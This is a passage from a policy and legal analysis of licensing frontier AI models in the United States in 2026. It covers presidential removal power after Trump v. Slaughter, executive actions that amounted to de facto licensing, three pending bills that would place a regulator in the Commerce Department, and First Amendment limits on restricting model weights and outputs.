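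On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire members of the FTC without alleging misconduct. Trump had fired two Democratic members the year before because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners from such firings. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who use that power must answer to him. Using it includes writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them on the government's behalf. An AI licensing agency would almost certainly do all three, so the president could probably fire its leaders too.

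On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because of that institution's distinct history, which a new AI agency would lack. The dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

Congress might still be able to protect members of a purely advisory commission like Calo's from dismissal, because the Court left open whether such protection is allowed for bodies that exercise no executive power. The commission could examine models and publish its findings, leaving the decision to an official whom the president can fire. The official could ignore the findings, but the public would be able to see that.

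The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests other restraints on the agency that makes the decision. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees. Congress can set procedures, require a quorum, or require a supermajority vote, so that at least one member from the minority party has to agree on a commission balanced between the parties. With such restraints, the agency may act slowly or not at all.

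The effect of paralysis depends on the kind of law Congress passes. If every model needs approval, an agency without a quorum keeps all new models off the market. If developers may release models unless the agency objects, it can't block any of them. A president who wanted the result that the law produces could bring it about by firing members or leaving posts vacant, so these restraints are weaker than the removal protection they would replace.

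A mistaken grant of licensing power would also be hard to undo. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a concurring opinion that a president would probably veto any bill taking power from agencies he controls. Congress might then need two-thirds of both houses to withdraw a power it had granted by a simple majority.

### Control without a licensing law in 2026

While Congress debated, the executive branch began using its existing powers to control some AI releases, a sharp change of direction. Within hours of taking office in January 2025, Trump had rescinded a Biden-era order requiring frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, as Loesel recounts in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026). A president can quickly revoke a safety rule that rests only on an executive order.

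On 6 May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to the president, said that new models should be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug". Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, was much milder. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, it told the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, then design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified. The government would get access to qualifying models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

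Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, issuing a directive under export-control law that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the directive as a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which had gone on general release three days earlier. American law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, so a company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities may have to cut off everyone. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

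OpenAI was next, confirming on 26 June that its GPT-5.6 models would at first go only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. Officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. By early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force announced in October, had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

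The liberal Center for American Progress regards the framework as voluntary "in name only". By late June, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had similarly called it de facto involuntary licensing. An October analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, also described it as de facto licensing.

One conclusion is that Congress should replace the current case-by-case approach with a proper statute. A drug company knows what evidence the FDA expects and can challenge a refusal in court, whereas an AI developer faces a classified benchmark and an unpublished framework. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes interventions made without clear rules. Court review is limited because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets companies challenge federal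 agencies. When a company yields to a request, as OpenAI did, there may be no formal decision to challenge, so a judge may never consider whether Congress authorised the request.

Others saw the same events as a warning about giving officials approval power at all. The administration had argued with Anthropic for months over the limits the company wanted on military uses of its Claude models, and had labelled it a supply chain risk, so some observers suspected that the June directive was retaliation. The public evidence does not establish this, but without published criteria nobody can rule it out. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called the result the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the directive as part of a wider habit of governing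 through broad executive discretion.

The fear of misuse is reasonable, but it doesn't favour leaving the law as it is, because the intervention that prompted it needed no licensing statute. A new law would reduce the danger only if it also limited the discretion officials already have, by requiring published standards, written reasons, deadlines and quick access to a court. A law that added a licensing power but left export-control powers unchanged would give a hostile administration two ways to act against a company.

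Existing powers had mixed results over the summer. Commerce acted within three days of Fable 5's release, faster than any ordinary licensing process could. But it acted after the release, and it succeeded because Anthropic ran the model on computers it controlled and could switch off access. If Anthropic had published the weights, a directive three days later would have come too late.

### Three bills, all in the Commerce Department

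Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider three later proposals from members of Congress serious attempts to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how close they come to premarket approval.

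| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests the model | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The model must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |
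| FRONTIER Act | Revised version by Representative Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff announced, is the closest to an FDA for AI. Hashim and colleagues describe it as full licensing that would in effect formalise the administration's present approach, but they rate the SAFE AI Act draft as the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, which would address a gap that worried Anderljung and colleagues. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

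These powers are wider than the FDA's powers over drugs, and they would go to a body short of money and staff. Most would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Until then, the draft would mostly add a clearer legal basis for the kind of intervention Commerce made in June. The release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises "due process", but the value of that promise depends largely on whether it covers the emergency orders.

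The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version, H.R. 9925, in July, with Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. It scaled its requirements to the developer's size and set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision, so the SAFE AI Act is the only bipartisan proposal of the three.

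Supporters of private verifiers think they can keep up with the technology better than officials can. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, wants a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, competition could reward the most lenient ones. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes an earlier draft of the bill under which CAISI would license the verifiers and developers would pay $1 million per violation. That fine would be small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets.

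None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Tutt would have disliked this, because he expected rules that varied from state to state to stifle innovation. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that is closer to Tutt's position on state laws. It would let the federal government block models and would override state AI laws.

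Putting the regulator in Commerce has practical advantages. CAISI is already there, though a Commerce Secretary created it and a later one could abolish it unless Congress writes it into law. After *Slaughter*, a separate commission would also be less independent than it once was, so Congress gives up less by choosing a department. But Commerce exists largely to promote American business, which gives it the kind of conflict of interest that Bar-Gill and Warren saw in the bank regulators. Senator Bernie Sanders's more drastic bill would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). A separate department would have no duty to promote trade, but the president could still fire its secretary at will.

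The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these proposals that it has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors would have to start again in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, and a Republican president will still hold the veto.

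## Would the First Amendment allow the government to license AI models?

If Congress passed one of these bills, a developer whose model the government blocked could sue under the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The result would depend partly on whether the licence restricts a model's weights, its source code or its outputs. Source code is the text that programmers write, including the programs that train and run a model. Outputs are the words, images and software that the model generates for users.

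The government needs only a rational reason to restrict something that is not speech. When it restricts speech, judges usually apply one of two tests. They apply intermediate scrutiny to a content-neutral rule, such as a limit on the volume of music in a park. The government must then show a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the rule must not burden much more speech than necessary. Judges apply strict scrutiny to a rule that singles out speech for its content. The government must then show a compelling interest and generally has to use the least restrictive means of serving it.

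### Three cases about code

The closest precedents come from challenges to 1990s export rules that restricted encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department refused to let him publish the source code or his paper about it. A district court held that both were speech, and it thought object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was speech too. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also ruled for Bernstein, but it limited its decision to source code. It said cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations.

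The Ninth Circuit then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with a larger group of judges, and the government let Bernstein post his work before they ruled. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding precedent, though other courts have often cited it. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, objects to the slogan "code is speech" that grew out of the case. He thinks the decision meant only that code can be speech, and that a judge still has to decide whether a particular piece of code is.

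Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing such code, but said he would need a licence to export it electronically. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the case back to the lower court without striking down the licensing rules, which Commerce had just amended. The court said national security could outweigh the interest in speech, but the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural". An AI agency would probably have to produce test results to meet that standard.

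The third case is the most useful to a regulator because it shows that a restriction on code can survive even if the code is speech. Film studios had won an order that stopped Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, from posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech but upheld the order. Unlike a recipe, which does nothing until a cook reads it and acts, a program can run at the click of a mouse. Because the order targeted what DeCSS did, the judges treated the order as content-neutral.

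### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks weights are clearly not speech. A typical model has billions of them, and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean by reading them. People distribute weights mainly so that computers can run the model. He borrows a comparison from another law professor, Orin Kerr: handing somebody a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

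He allows two exceptions. First, a restriction that kept people from using a model at all might violate their rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would. Most people, however, use AI models through online services and don't need the weights. Second, if someone published weights to protest AI regulation, the government would have to satisfy a form of intermediate scrutiny.

Michel Paradis, a lawyer who teaches at Columbia, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He regards a language model's weights as data that represent a large body of human speech. People choose which speech to include, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority said that compiling other people's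 speech is expressive, and Paradis sees training a model as another way of compiling it. He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read weights, because nobody can read the etchings on a CD either. *Universal v. Corley* supports him here, since the judges thought a novel written in ones and zeros would still be speech.

The CD comparison is limited because a CD player reproduces a song that somebody recorded, while a model produces sentences that nobody wrote. Paradis admits that models abstract from their sources far more than ordinary compression does, but argues that existing law gives no reason for this to matter. His editorial argument would be strong against a law telling developers which books to train on. It is weaker against a rule that denies licenses based on a model's hacking ability, because that leaves the developer's choice of training material alone. Rozenshtein, Peter Salib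 and Doni Bloomfield argue in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that such a rule restricts weights because of what they do. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) likewise treats the release of weights as conduct.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) distinguish a model's weights from the algorithms used to train and run it. They argue that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because engineers write them in readable languages such as Python and discuss them with one another. They think it probably doesn't protect the weights, which are more like object code. Paradis argues that algorithms get less protection than weights, because algorithms are instructions. Mark and Scher have the better reading of the code cases, which depend on whether people use the code to communicate with each other. But they note that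 the Supreme Court had never decided whether software or a language model's output is speech.

### Are outputs speech, and whose?

An agency can hardly judge a model without examining its outputs, so the First Amendment might protect a developer because of those outputs even if it doesn't protect the model's weights.

Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a chatbot answers a question. The model has no constitutional rights. Its makers cannot predict the answer and may disagree with it, and the user asked because they didn't know it. A company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it, so the company cannot claim the answer as its own speech either.

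Salib would still give AI outputs some protection, because people have an interest in hearing them and use them as tools for their own writing. For the interest in hearing them, he relies on *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government deny entry to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics wanted to hear. The Court required only a legitimate and genuine reason. For outputs used as writing tools, he would apply intermediate scrutiny.

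Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, would protect outputs much more strongly. They find it hard to say whether a company speaks through sentences it never foresaw, but think the question may not need an answer because users' rights are enough to protect the outputs. Readers have a right to read Aristotle, for example, even though the dead have no rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. Users are also speakers. A person who drafts an essay with a chatbot is using it as a tool for speech, and courts already protect people who use a camera to film the police.

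The two sides disagree about how strong a listener's rights are when the speaker has none. Salib reads *Lamont* as a case about privacy and forced disclosure. He answers the objection that *Mandel* was only about immigration by noting that the Court gave strong protection to a foreign union organiser who was already in the United States. This shows that the speaker's status matters, but not that listeners' rights are equally weak in ordinary life. Salib's other main example, interviews with prisoners, also involves a setting where the government has unusual control. Volokh and colleagues have the stronger case on ordinary conversation with a chatbot.

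Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, adds that developers are editors because they choose the training data and decide what a model will refuse to say. He answers the argument that AI is a product like any other by noting that a book is a product too. He also criticises a Florida judge who declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's words as speech, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The case later settled. Barthold mainly argues against bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from chatbots. His argument is harder to apply to a model that breaks into a computer network or shuts down a power station, because it isn't informing anyone of anything by doing so.

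Even if the First Amendment protected AI outputs, the law could still restrict some of them. Volokh (2024) argues in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that existing exceptions, such as the one for defamation, would apply to AI as they do to people.

### Why permits are a special problem

A permit system lets officials block speech before the public hears it, while a law that punishes speech applies only afterward. Officials can suppress something simply by delaying a permit, and the public may never learn what it missed. Judges call a restriction imposed before publication a prior restraint and presume that it is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

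A rare exception came in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A newspaper then published similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on it. The case is weak support for restraining AI research papers, whose dangers are harder to demonstrate than those of a hydrogen bomb.

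Mark and Scher distinguish an outright ban on publication from a licensing scheme, which courts sometimes accept if it has the right procedures. The leading case is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court held that a censor must either grant the licence or go to court within a short fixed time. The censor must also prove that the film is unprotected, and the court must decide promptly. Other cases require narrow and definite standards, so that officials cannot refuse whatever they dislike. In 1971 the Court read time limits into a customs law on obscene imports, allowing 14 days to start a case and 60 more to finish it.

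These rules are a poor fit for an agency modelled on the FDA. Drug law makes the applicant prove safety, but *Freedman* puts the burden of proof on the government. A ten-month review would be far too slow, and an agency that blocked every model because it lacked a quorum would be worse. Congress could reduce the conflict by abandoning drug-style approval and letting a developer release a model unless the agency objected by a deadline and defended its objection in court.

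The Court has relaxed *Freedman* in two later cases. In 1990, three justices would have let Dallas require sexually oriented businesses to go to court themselves if refused a licence, because a business has a strong incentive to fight a refusal. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that content-neutral permits for park events do not need *Freedman*'s procedures, though they still need adequate standards and effective court review. Mark and Scher think AI licensing could survive on this basis even if models are speech. But they expect some licensing rules to be content-based and advise legislators to plan for the stricter tests.

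### A refusal on cyber-risk grounds

Suppose a company applies to publish the weights of a new model. In the agency's tests, the model breaks into a well-defended corporate network without help. The agency refuses within 30 days, citing a published standard, and explains that anyone who downloads the weights could remove the safeguards.

A judge who agrees with Rozenshtein would rule against the company because the weights contain no speech. One who follows *Universal v. Corley* would accept that they might contain some, then ask whether the agency's refusal is content-neutral. The agency had to examine what the model wrote, but it was trying to prevent break-ins. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that a law that on its face singles out a subject is content-based even if its purpose is innocent. In 2022 it held that a rule is not content-based merely because officials must read a sign to apply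 it. A standard that measures successful attacks should therefore be safer from a First Amendment challenge than one that forbids text about hacking.

Under intermediate scrutiny, the agency would probably win. Preventing serious cyberattacks is a substantial interest, the test results are evidence of real harm, and the company can still publish its research and sell access online. Under strict scrutiny, which Paradis would apply, the case would be close. The agency could argue that only refusing the license would work, because nobody can add safeguards to copies already in circulation. Mark and Scher also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

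Now suppose the company keeps the weights and asks to sell access to the same model as an online service. If the agency refuses, its decision is harder to defend, although the danger comes from the same abilities. The refusal would deny many people a tool for reading and writing, so users' rights count for more. The agency also has milder options, because a company that runs the model itself can check customers' identities, block attacks and cut off anyone who misuses it. Salib's tests might still allow a complete refusal if those measures fail. If Volokh and colleagues are right, the agency would have to show that no licence condition would be enough, and a judge might well order it to approve the model with restrictions.

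Other facts could reverse either result. If equally capable weights were already free to download, the refusal would prevent little harm, and the agency might fail even intermediate scrutiny. If the agency objected to the model's persuasiveness instead of its hacking, the feared harm would come from readers changing their minds, which is what the First Amendment protects most strongly. The Lawfare article, which defends safety laws, argues that a regulator would also lose if it rejected applications unread or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. It argues that a good-faith test that no current model passes would be lawful, just as a ban on fires in a dry year is lawful even if it stops protesters from burning effigies.

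The agency would almost certainly lose in court if it refused the licence because the model criticised the president. The same three authors accept that courts would strike down a law that banned AI from criticising the government. This is in tension with Salib's use of *Mandel*, because the law that kept the Belgian out targeted people who advocated communism. Salib does require a reason that is not a pretext, so an agency that invented a cyber risk to hide a political motive would fail his test too.

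A developer could also claim that officials were punishing it for its own speech. This argument does not depend on whether model weights or outputs are speech. Anthropic made this claim in its 2026 suit over the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the company alleged that the government had retaliated against it for its statements about AI safety and punished it for lobbying. A licensing agency would give developers more occasions to make such claims, and published standards would make the claims easier to judge.

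### Disclosure instead of permission

Requiring companies to publish information avoids the problem of prior restraint, but the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. California's AB 2013 requires AI developers to post summaries of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's xAI sued as the law took effect at the start of 2026.

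On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that he treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare products. He applied a form of intermediate scrutiny instead of the lenient test that courts often use for factual and uncontroversial disclosures, and he warned that xAI might still win later. The company's appeal was pending at the Ninth Circuit in June.

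Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. By that standard, a law requiring a developer to publish its model's scores on a cyber test would be safer from a First Amendment challenge than one requiring it to tell the public how dangerous it thinks the model is.
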